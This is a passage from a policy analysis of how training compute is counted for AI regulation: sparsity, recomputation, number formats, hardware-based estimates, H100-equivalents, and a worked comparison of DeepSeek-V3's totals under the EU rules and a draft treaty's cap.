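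The doubled rate distorts any estimate that multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. A thousand H100s that run for 28 days at 40 per cent of their ordinary 16-bit peak perform about 9.6 × 10^23 operations. If someone copies the doubled rate from the datasheet and keeps the 40 per cent, the estimate rises to 1.9 × 10^24, and a run that complies with a cap of 10^24 appears to be almost twice the limit. The reverse mistake could help a developer understate a run. The same chips reach only 20 per cent of the doubled peak, and multiplying that percentage by the ordinary peak gives 4.8 × 10^23. A rule should require both peak speed and utilisation to be based on the ordinary peak.

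This applies even to a run that uses the pattern. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, but they also advise developers who use the pattern to substitute "the according peak FLOP performance". If they mean the doubled rate, the estimate would include the skipped operations that their rule excludes.

Actual speedups are usually well below twofold. Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, measured matrix multiplication at about 1.5 times the ordinary speed, and estimate that this would make the whole training run of a very large model 1.2 times as fast. On NVIDIA's B200, *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports results ranging from a slowdown on small batches to a doubling of speed on large ones. Qin found that running a trained model at the next lower precision, if the chip supported it, was faster and more accurate than adding the 2:4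 pattern. Two widely used programs for running compressed models dropped support for the pattern in 2026 because few people relied on it.

Training with the pattern is harder than running a finished model with it. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros have to fall in groups of four along the direction in which the chip adds up products. The backward pass uses the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so a pattern that fits the forward pass generally doesn't fit the backward pass. Forcing zeros into a finished model can also make it much less accurate. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *SlideSparse* that doing so cut a Qwen3 model's accuracy on reasoning from 54 to 15 per cent.

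Madhyastha and colleagues got around these problems by training with sparse matrices first and full ones later. Their 1-billion-parameter model spent half its training steps in each mode and ended with a loss of 2.755, against 2.758 for an ordinary run. They estimated a speed-up of about 1.37 times from tests of separate operations. For a 7-billion-parameter model they report 1.39 times, but only 10,000 of its 48,000 steps were sparse. Even if those steps had taken no time, a run of that length would have been only 1.26 times as fast.

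If developers adopt such methods, a rule that counts only non-zero parameters will lower their operation counts. When half of a model's operations are in layers that follow the 2:4 pattern, the count falls by a quarter. In the experiment with the smaller model, skipping these operations had no visible effect on quality, so the developer could do more training within the same count.

### Zeros that chips still multiply

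Most chips can skip zeros only in a few fixed patterns. When zeros don't fit one of these patterns, the chip multiplies by them like any other number. Casper and colleagues would count these multiplications, because the hardware carries them out and developers often use zeros to improve the model. Dropout, for example, sets random values to zero during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Erben and colleagues would leave out operations on parameters that are zero, whether or not the chip skips them.

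These rules can give compute counts that differ roughly tenfold for the same experiment. Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in *Reproducibility Report Rigging the Lottery*, tested a method for training image-recognition networks in which 90 per cent of the parameters are zero. They used an ordinary graphics card and simulated the zeros with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches parameters off. The card still had to process the full matrices, but they reported the training compute as a tenth of the full network's, on the assumption that the software could exploit the zeros. Casper and colleagues' rule would count roughly the full amount. Researchers still calculate reductions the first way. Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026), in *AC/DC on a Budget*, describe theirs as "theoretical FLOPs".

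The results suggest that counting only non-zero operations reflects a network's capability better than counting all of them, though it slightly understates that capability. The network with 90 per cent zeros classified 91.7 per cent of images correctly, compared with 89.0 per cent for a small dense network with about the same number of non-zero operations and 93.4 per cent for the full network. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the comparison may not hold for language models.

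A cap is easier to verify if the rule counts every operation the hardware performs. An inspector who monitors the chips sees every multiplication, while a developer who wants to deduct nine-tenths of them has to prove which parameters were zero at each stage of training. Many methods change which parameters are zero as training proceeds. Under this rule, developers could still lower their total honestly by using hardware that skips multiplications by zero, but the same model, trained on the same data, would then have different totals on different chips.

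Activations, the intermediate results that a model computes from its input, can also be zero. In some designs, more than 90 per cent of the activations in certain layers are zero, according to Madhyastha and colleagues. Erben and colleagues exclude only zero parameters, so their rule would count operations on zero activations in full. This is sensible, because the zeros differ from one token to the next and nobody could calculate the deduction before training.

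### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 50 layers that each produce 2 gigabytes of activations. Storing them all would take 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. If the software keeps only the input to each layer, at 0.1 gigabytes apiece, it needs 5 gigabytes, plus 2 for the layer it is working on. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward again to recompute the discarded activations.

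Recomputing the activations in every layer amounts to a second forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token. This raises the total from six to eight, an increase of a third. Developers can also recompute only the activations that take the most memory to store, which adds fewer operations.

The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude recomputation. The Forum argues that recomputation does not make the model more capable, which is right, because the repeated calculation produces the same numbers as the first one. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models on identical data, and the one with less memory per chip would have a total a third higher. A run of 8 × 10^23 operations would count as 1.07 × 10^24 and exceed a cap of 10^24.

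Casper and colleagues would count recomputation, because any exclusion could give developers a way to hide work. A repeated forward pass looks the same as a new one in a chip's activity log, so a developer could label useful training as recomputation. But the usual method repeats at most one forward pass per training step, which is a quarter of all operations performed. A rule could therefore allow a deduction of up to a quarter and require evidence for anything larger. This would keep the Forum's principle of excluding recomputation while limiting how much work developers could hide.

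The choice rarely matters under the EU's threshold. A company that wrongly included full recomputation would overstate its compute by 25 per cent of the figure it reported, which is within the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows.

### Attention over long texts

Erben and colleagues calculated how many operations the simple formula misses by leaving out attention, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and around 5 per cent used texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more.

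The ratio given earlier, context length divided by 12 times the model's width, gives almost the same answer. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the omitted work is about 4 per cent of the counted work for the shorter texts and 67 per cent for the longer ones. Weighted by each length's share of the training, the average is 7 per cent. If Meta had used the longer texts throughout, the simple formula would have omitted two-fifths of the operations. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula in most cases and a more detailed one if most of the training uses texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

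Attention raises a similar problem to the one with zeros. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so about half of all possible pairs are unnecessary, but some software computes every pair and discards half of the results. The 67 per cent covers only the necessary pairs, and a count of every operation the chip performs could be twice as high.

### Getting the same result with fewer operations

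Even the number of operations a design "requires" depends on how the software multiplies matrices. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices ordinarily takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications but more additions. His method also works on large matrices divided into four blocks, where the extra additions matter much less. Using it once saves almost an eighth of the operations, and using it again within each block brings the saving to almost a quarter. The method tends to increase rounding errors and suits current AI chips poorly, so developers have had little reason to use it.

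A cap on operations performed would give developers a reason to use a matrix multiplication method that needs fewer operations, because applying the method twice would let them do almost a third more training within the same limit. The formula based on parameters and tokens doesn't have this loophole, since it assumes ordinary multiplication whatever method the software uses. A rule that relies on hardware records should state the same assumption.

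In a model with one-bit parameters, every parameter is either 1 or −1, so the chip can add or subtract each input instead of multiplying it. This removes one operation in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, reducing the count from six operations per parameter per token to four. Erben and colleagues suggest that the count could fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a one-bit design. They base this figure on energy use, which is 0.20 trillionths of a joule for BitNet's operations and 7.66 for the 16-bit operations they replace. But this weights operations by energy, and the same study recommends counting all operations equally at every precision. At 0.16 operations per parameter per token, a developer could do about 38 times as much one-bit training as 16-bit training under the same cap.

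## Counting across different kinds of hardware

A developer can calculate training compute from a model's parameters and tokens, but outsiders often know neither. They can start from the machines instead. The European Commission accepts both methods and gives this formula for the second:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

### Where the four inputs come from

The number of chips and the running time appear in a company's logs or a cloud provider's bills. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet, and it has to match the number format used in the run and exclude the doubled rate for sparse matrices.

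Utilisation is the hardest input to obtain. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, so someone who knows the other three inputs exactly could still get a total that is wrong by a factor of three. Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" for the share of time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy all the time and reach only 35 per cent of its peak speed. Entering 100 per cent in the formula would then nearly triple the total.

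Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If they put that figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and leaves 6 × parameters × tokens. The two methods then agree automatically, so comparing them can't expose a false parameter count. Checking the count requires a separate measurement, such as a reading from the chips' activity counters. Those counters include the operations used to recompute activations, which an inspector would have to subtract under the Commission's rules.

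An inspector can sometimes establish that a cap was not exceeded without knowing the chips' utilisation. 100 H100s running for 30 days at their 8-bit peak could perform at most 5.1 × 10^23 operations. If they used no number format shorter than 8 bits, they could not have exceeded a cap of 10^24 operations, however efficient the software was.

### The Commission's Model H

The Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of an unnamed language model, Model H, which has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 hours of H100 time. They assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation:

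370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines print the result as 6.5 × 10^23. By the usual formula, a model of this size would need about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list.

Model H's size, chip type and hours match those of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. If Model H is that model, the parameter-based estimate is 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. Either the chips ran at only about 5 per cent of their peak speed, or some of the hours were used for other work.

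The difference affects the model's legal status, because the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its main indicator that a language model is general-purpose. Model H is well above that threshold by one method and below it by the other. An image model in the same list, which took 200,000 hours on A100s, is also close to the threshold. Its training compute is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the Commission's 50 per cent utilisation and 8.6 × 10^22 at 40 per cent, Epoch AI's suggested default for models other than language models.

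### How well the two methods agree

The methods usually agree much better than this. Epoch AI compared them for a few models and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues report an average difference of 1.4 times across 23 models, with a spread of 0.68. The two sets of estimates were also closely correlated, with an R² of 0.897, but a high correlation is easy to get when models vary enormously in size, and it is weak evidence of accuracy near a legal limit. The comparison also covers only models whose developers published enough detail for both methods.

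The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a company's two estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4, and it reports the lower one when the higher one is correct, its error is 40 per cent, which is more than the Commission allows. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with the same 30 per cent margin, a regulator could be sure of compliance only for runs reported below 7.7 × 10^23. A regulator that required this certainty would in effect lower the cap by almost a quarter.

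Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design, because utilisation is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. However, this method can't separate work that a rule counts from work that the rule excludes if both run on the same chips.

In their annex, Erben and colleagues recommend combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean:

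combined estimate = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate and never more than twice that estimate, which makes it risky for a cap. Suppose a run actually used 3 × 10^24 operations, and the developer reports that figure by one method but 5 × 10^23 by the other. Their harmonic mean is 8.6 × 10^23, below a cap of 10^24. Erben and colleagues suggest detecting false reports by looking for differences of more than tenfold, but that test would miss this sixfold gap. It would be safer to use the higher estimate until the developer can explain the difference. For Llama 3.2 1B, Meta could explain it by documenting what the chips did during the 370,000 hours.

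### Matching the peak to the number format

A single default for utilisation doesn't work across number formats. In NVIDIA's tests, the chips' peak speed at 4 bits was four times their peak at 16 bits, but training at 4 bits was only 1.59 times as fast. A developer who reached 50 per cent utilisation at 16 bits would therefore reach about 20 per cent at 4 bits. Combining the 4-bit peak with the 50 per cent figure would overstate the run's computation by a factor of 2.5.

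For an ordinary run that mixes formats, Erben and colleagues would look only at the matrix multiplications, since the 32-bit work around them is negligible. The choice is harder when several models share a chip. A developer might train one model with 16-bit numbers while another model generates text with 8-bit numbers, and monitoring tools can't measure how much of the chip's work belongs to each. In that case, they recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format for all the work. This may overestimate the total, which they consider the safer error.

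If an H100 spends half its time in each of the two formats, at the same utilisation, following this advice overstates its work by a third, enough to make a legal run near a cap look illegal. A developer could avoid this by running the two jobs on separate chips.

### GPUs, TPUs and Ascend chips

Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that NVIDIA sells. Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and Huawei makes Ascend chips. When a run uses several types, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and multiplies the result by average utilisation.

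The Commission's formula uses the average peak performance and average utilisation of all the chips, which can give the wrong answer if chip types differ in utilisation. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak and 1,000 A100s at 60 per cent. Together they perform 583,000 trillion operations per second. The average peak is 650.5 trillion per chip and the average utilisation is 50 per cent, so the formula gives 650,500 trillion, about 12 per cent too much. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids the error.

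The evidence that Epoch AI collected for its guide doesn't support assigning each type of chip a standard utilisation, as the old export-control formula APP did with its weights of 0.9 and 0.3. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reached about 25 per cent on NVIDIA chips, while researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft later reached 43 to 52 per cent. On TPUs, Google reached 39 per cent with one model and 56.5 per cent with another. These figures are several years old, but they suggest that the software and the year matter at least as much as the type of chip.

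A count of operations performed can correct for low utilisation, but a comparison of computing capacity usually can't, because it uses peak speeds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cautions that a system's theoretical performance may not match its usefulness for large-scale training. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts one of Huawei's largest sites at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee filled with NVIDIA chips. If the site's Ascend chips reached only two-thirds of the NVIDIA chips' utilisation, it could do less than 5 per cent as much training as Colossus 2.

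### Integer operations

The 2023 US executive order counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU counts only operations on floating-point numbers. State legislation has since adopted the order's phrase. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses it in a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 included it.

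The wording closes a gap, because an H100 performs 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations at the same peak speed. Read literally, though, it also covers the integer arithmetic that any program uses to track memory addresses. A rule could avoid this by counting only matrix multiplications, whatever type of number they use.

Counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones still leaves open which number format to use when a law limits machines. The executive order also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or 50,500 at their 8-bit speed. It takes 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips at 16 bits, or about 6,700 at 4 bits. "Theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format, so each new short format would bring clusters with fewer chips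 under the rule.

### The H100-equivalent

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one NVIDIA H100. It is easier to picture than quadrillions of operations per second, but like CO2e it depends on the chosen metric. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, floating-point or integer, because it believes major developers now widely use 8-bit formats. By that measure, one Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100s. A chip that reaches a given speed only with 8-bit integers counts as much as one that reaches it with 8-bit floating-point numbers, even if its owner needs floating-point numbers for training.

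The MIRI draft defines the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The two measures are equivalent for an H100 but not for every other chip. The table compares two NVIDIA chips with an H100 on each measure.

| Measure | One Blackwell Ultra | One H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 H100s | 0.15 |
| 8-bit speed | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| TPP | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 3.6 | 1.2 |

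The draft would require anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. That limit allows six Blackwell Ultras if chips are compared by 16-bit speed, but only four if they are compared by TPP, the measure the draft adds up across a cluster.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long an illegal run on them would take. They calculate that, at 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which their monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. Both figures are for 8-bit training, although the draft defines its unit at 16 bits. With 16-bit numbers, reaching the cap would take four years.

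Cost and detection also influenced the choice of limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are difficult to find. Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce and suggest it might have to fall to eight.

#### Why the draft also limits memory

The limit originally covered only computing speed. Scher and colleagues added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to prevent illicit distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run across many separate clusters that exchange updates over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could in principle reach 10^24 operations in about 73 days instead of the two years one cluster would need, though communication delays would slow them down.

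The draft already forbids this, because it treats chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task. But inspectors may not know that the chips are connected. The draft's other test is whether the links between chips are faster than 25 gigabits per second, and developers can design distributed training to need much less bandwidth.

A memory limit makes each hidden cluster less useful. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser state. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, before allowing for activations. To train a larger model, a developer would have to split it between sites, which requires far more communication.

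The H20 shows why speed alone is a poor measure of a chip. It is slow at arithmetic but has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the original H100. With only the speed limit, someone could keep 106 H20s in an unmonitored cluster, with enough memory for a model of over 600 billion parameters. The memory limit reduces that to 13 chips. Scher and colleagues still regard speed as the most important measure, but like the 2026 export rule, their draft sets separate limits, so it doesn't need to convert between speed and memory.

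### Devices with no operations to count

Some experimental devices compute without performing separate arithmetic steps. An analog chip can store a model's parameters as electrical conductances, which determine how easily current flows. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. If voltages of 0.2 and 0.5 are applied to conductances of 3 and 4, the wire carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.6 units of current. Some optical chips do the same with light, dimming each beam by a set proportion and adding up the brightness at a detector.

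A regulator could count the operations that an ordinary chip would need for the same result. Each use of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of conductances would then count as 2 million operations. The grid has no bit length, because electrical noise limits its precision, so weighting operations by bits would require someone to measure the noise first. Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, would not require that measurement.

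Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, are harder to fit into this scheme. Their artificial neurons typically send a pulse only when their input is strong enough, and each pulse triggers an addition at every connection it reaches. Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, and 5 per cent of the first group send a pulse. The chip performs 50,000 additions, while an ordinary layer of the same size would take 2 million operations. Counting the chip's own operations therefore gives a total 40 times lower than counting those of the equivalent ordinary layer.

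Without an ordinary equivalent for comparison, the count depends almost entirely on the theory behind it. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that a human brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second, which they describe as three orders of magnitude above earlier estimates. Their figure is speculative because they derived it from simulations of very small groups of neurons. If it were right, a brain would reach the MIRI draft's cap in less than two days, whereas at a rate a thousand times lower it would take about five years.

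The formula based on parameters and tokens still works for analog and optical devices that train ordinary neural networks, because it doesn't depend on the hardware. It could fail for devices that learn without a backward pass, since four of the six operations it counts per parameter per token come from that pass.

Monitoring may be a bigger problem than counting. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", meaning those made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. An analog or optical chip made with an older process would fall outside the definition, so its owner would not have to declare it, although the cap on training would still apply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have to update the agreement if a new approach to AI needed fewer specialised chips.

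### Growth depends on the unit

The choice of unit also changes how fast computing capacity appears to grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second. In H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million, because the newer chips are faster.

New sales and installed stock grow at different rates even in the same unit. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stock can grow faster than sales after a boom. If sales in three successive years are 10, 60 and 150 units, they grow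 2.5-fold in the third year, while the stock rises from 70 to 220, or more than threefold.

| What Epoch AI measured | Unit | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| New sales of all AI chips, since 2024 | Computing power | 2.5-fold a year |
| Installed stock, since 2022 | Computing power | 3.3-fold a year |
| Installed stock, year to mid-2026 | 8-bit computing power | 2.6-fold |
| Installed stock, year to mid-2026 | Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold |
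| Largest single data centre | Computing power | 3.3-fold a year |
| Largest single data centre | Electrical power | 2.3-fold a year |

The widest gap in the table is between two measures of the same stock of chips over the same year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the amount of work the chips could do running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as their 8-bit computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does.

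Operations also don't convert to text at a fixed rate. Epoch AI estimated that the world's chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from one large model at the end of 2025. The 40-fold range comes from differences in the length of the text in each request.

A treaty's choice of unit determines what a limit on chip production would allow. The MIRI draft would let governments cap annual AI chip production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but it doesn't specify a unit for "total annual production". If the limit counted chips, owners could replace a million H100s with a million Blackwell Ultras, raising their capacity to 2.5 million H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, or 3.8 million by TPP.

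## One training run under several counting rules

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test of these rules because they treat several of its features differently. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it mostly with 8-bit numbers. The company has also published more about the run than most developers do.

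DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported using about 2.66 million chip hours on NVIDIA's H800, the version of the H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, gives a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip hours, which is close to the reported total.

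### Six totals for the same run

If every operation counts as one, the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is roughly the total under the rules of the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission. It is also the total under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which uses the higher of two counts, in this case the plain count.

Each of the other totals in the table comes from changing one thing. Converting by bit length halves the total if the reference is a 16-bit operation and quarters it if the reference is a 32-bit one. If DeepSeek had recomputed all its activations, and the rule counted that work, the 6 in the formula would become 8. Using total parameters replaces 37 billion with 671 billion. The chip-hour estimate multiplies 2.66 million hours by the H800's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second and by the 50 per cent utilisation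 that the European Commission assumed for Model H.

The last column gives the number of tokens on which DeepSeek could have trained the same model before reaching a cap of 10^24.

| How the run is counted | Total FLOP | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Tokens allowed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit equivalents, by bit length | 8.2 × 10^23 | No | No | 18.0 |
| 16-bit equivalents, by bit length | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 9.0 |
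| Every operation as one | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 4.5 |
| Every operation as one, with full recomputation | 4.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 3.4 |
| Chip hours at half the 8-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | 1.6 |
| Total parameters instead of active ones | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

Five of the six totals exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, and one exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25. The chip-hour estimate is just below the EU's threshold and would exceed it if the regulator assumed 53 per cent utilisation instead of 50. Erben and colleagues consider anything from 20 to 60 per cent normal for language models.

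The last two totals come from mistakes, not from alternative counting rules. Nobody proposes counting total parameters, though a company could do so by misreading the European Commission's formula. The chip-hour estimate is wrong because 50 per cent is far too high for this run. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 39 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak but only 19 per cent of its 8-bit peak. At that speed, the chip hours give 3.7 × 10^24 operations. This result does not independently confirm the count, because their speed figure depends on their estimate of the operations per token.

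Scher and colleagues also assume half of the 8-bit peak when they estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, the chips would need about five years. The limit on unmonitored chips may therefore be safer than Scher and colleagues think, although better software would bring that time closer to two years.

### What the simple formula leaves out

Zhao and colleagues put the model's training at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations for the whole run. The simple formula gives 222 billion per token, and most of the difference is attention. Their speed of 385 trillion operations per second counts only the pairs of tokens that the model needs, and counting every pair raises it to 432 trillion. The gap implies that the necessary attention takes about 30 billion operations per token. Counting every pair would raise the run's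 total to 4.1 × 10^24.

A rule of thumb estimates the fraction that attention adds to the counted work as context length divided by 12 times the model's width. For DeepSeek-V3, with a context of 4,096 tokens and a width of 7,168, this gives 5 per cent, but the actual figure is about 14 per cent. The rule assumes a model of standard shape, and DeepSeek-V3 has unusually large attention layers for its width.

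Attention also affects the conversion by bit length, because DeepSeek kept it at 16 bits. DeepSeek did the same for the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 927 million parameters for the layer that takes in tokens and shows that the output layer has a separate set. The two layers have the same dimensions, so the output layer needs about 5.6 billion operations per token. Attention, the output layer and the routers together account for about 15 per cent of all operations.

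With those operations at 16 bits and the rest at 8, the run comes to 2.1 × 10^24 in 16-bit equivalents and 1.06 × 10^24 in 32-bit equivalents. The 32-bit figure is just above the cap, while the simple estimate in the table was below it. The 32-bit rule was the only one that seemed to permit DeepSeek-V3, and it would do so only if the developer could use the simplest formula and treat every operation as 8-bit.

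The table leaves out some smaller items too:

- later training, including work on longer texts, which took about 124,000 more chip hours, or 5 per cent
- an extra layer that DeepSeek trained alongside the model to predict one more token ahead, which adds roughly 4 per cent
- the few steps that DeepSeek did recompute to save memory, about 3 per cent
- experiments and abandoned runs, for which there is no good public figure

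The first three would not move any other total across either limit, though the later training would bring the chip-hour estimate to 9.9 × 10^24.

A larger uncertainty is whether to count the compute used to train the model's teacher. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and that the widely quoted $6 million training budget leaves out the cost of training R1. They would count the teacher's compute. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations, but adding that to DeepSeek-V3's total would count much of the work twice, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained base. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base only once when a developer merges related models, and a rule on teachers would need a similar provision.

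### How the spread compares with methane's

The highest total in the table is more than 70 times the lowest, but much of that spread comes from the two mistakes, which better guidance could prevent. Without them, the totals run from 8.2 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^24, a factor of 5.3. By comparison, the IPCC's 20-year factor for methane is 2.9 times its 100-year factor.

Even this narrower range overstates the disagreement. A rule with a 32-bit reference and one with a 16-bit reference both count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, so they differ only in their unit and rank all runs in the same order. A cap of 10^24 in 32-bit equivalents is the same as a cap of 2 × 10^24 in 16-bit equivalents. Changing methane's time horizon, by contrast, changes how much methane counts relative to CO2. The closest counterpart in computing is the choice between equal counting and bit-weighting, which changes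 the weight of an 8-bit operation relative to a 16-bit one by a factor of 2, and the weight of a 4-bit operation by a factor of 4.

That choice affects DeepSeek-V3's total more than the size of the change suggests, because about 85 per cent of the model's operations use the same 8-bit format. The dairy farm's mix of gases dilutes a change in one factor much more. Moving from GWP100 to GWP20 nearly triples methane's factor but only roughly doubles the farm's total, because the farm also emits CO2, whose factor stays at 1.

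DeepSeek's own tests give some evidence about which factor is better. Before the main run, it tried its 8-bit method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues report a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25 per cent compared with 16-bit training. If this refers to the gap in training loss, the rough conversion used earlier for 4-bit runs makes each 8-bit operation worth at least 0.95 of a 16-bit one. A total that reflected capability would then be at least 3.1 × 10^24, close to the plain count and about twice the bit-weighted one. Experiments like these can help settle the choice of factor once someone has decided that training loss is the right thing to compare, but no experiment on methane could settle the choice between 20 and 100 years.

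### What each cap would restrict and reward

Under equal counting, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek-V3's training after about 30 per cent of its data. DeepSeek could have avoided this by using fewer active parameters, better data or a more efficient training method, but not by changing the number format.

Equal counting strongly favours mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Under the same cap, a developer could therefore train DeepSeek-V3 on about ten times as much text as the Llama model, and would probably give up little performance by switching.

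If a regulator counted total parameters, DeepSeek-V3 would count as 4,026 billion operations per token, more than the dense Llama model, despite using a tenth as much computation. This would reverse the incentive, giving developers a reason to return to dense models, which use more chips and electricity to reach the same capability. The cap would in effect restrict the size of the stored model, which a regulator could do better by limiting size directly.

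Under bit-weighting with a 16-bit reference, DeepSeek-V3 still exceeds the cap. By the simple estimate, moving about 78 per cent of the operations from 8 bits to 4 would bring the run below 10^24 with the same parameters and data. This was not practical for DeepSeek because the H800 has no fast 4-bit arithmetic, but newer chips have it. The cap would then mostly restrict developers with older hardware.

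Counting recomputation would also favour developers with more chips or more memory. DeepSeek used just over 2,000 chips because of what Zhao and colleagues call policy and regulatory constraints. It found ways to avoid most recomputation, but a less skilled developer with the same cluster might have had to recompute much more.

A chip-hour rule with a fixed utilisation rewards fast software, because it does not count work done beyond the assumed rate. It can also penalise short number formats. NVIDIA's estimate that DeepSeek's 8-bit method was 38 per cent faster than 16-bit training implies that a 16-bit version of the run would have taken about 3.7 million chip hours. The regulator would then use the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half as high, so the estimate would fall from 9.5 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the run would use more chip time for the same operations. Using measured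 speeds would remove this distortion, but the regulator would have to trust or check the measurements.

### Five ways to draft the rule

A treaty's drafters could respond to these differences in several ways, most of which climate policy has tried in some form.

#### Report the components separately

A developer could report the inputs to the total before anyone applies a conversion factor. For DeepSeek-V3, these would include active and total parameters, tokens, the share of operations at each precision, recomputed work and chip hours. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that also covers data preparation and testing. For each activity, the developer would show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption.

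Countries report methane separately from CO2, so anyone can recalculate a country's total with another metric. Reporting training operations separately by precision would be just as useful, because a regulator who changed the factor for 4-bit operations could see which earlier runs the change would have affected.

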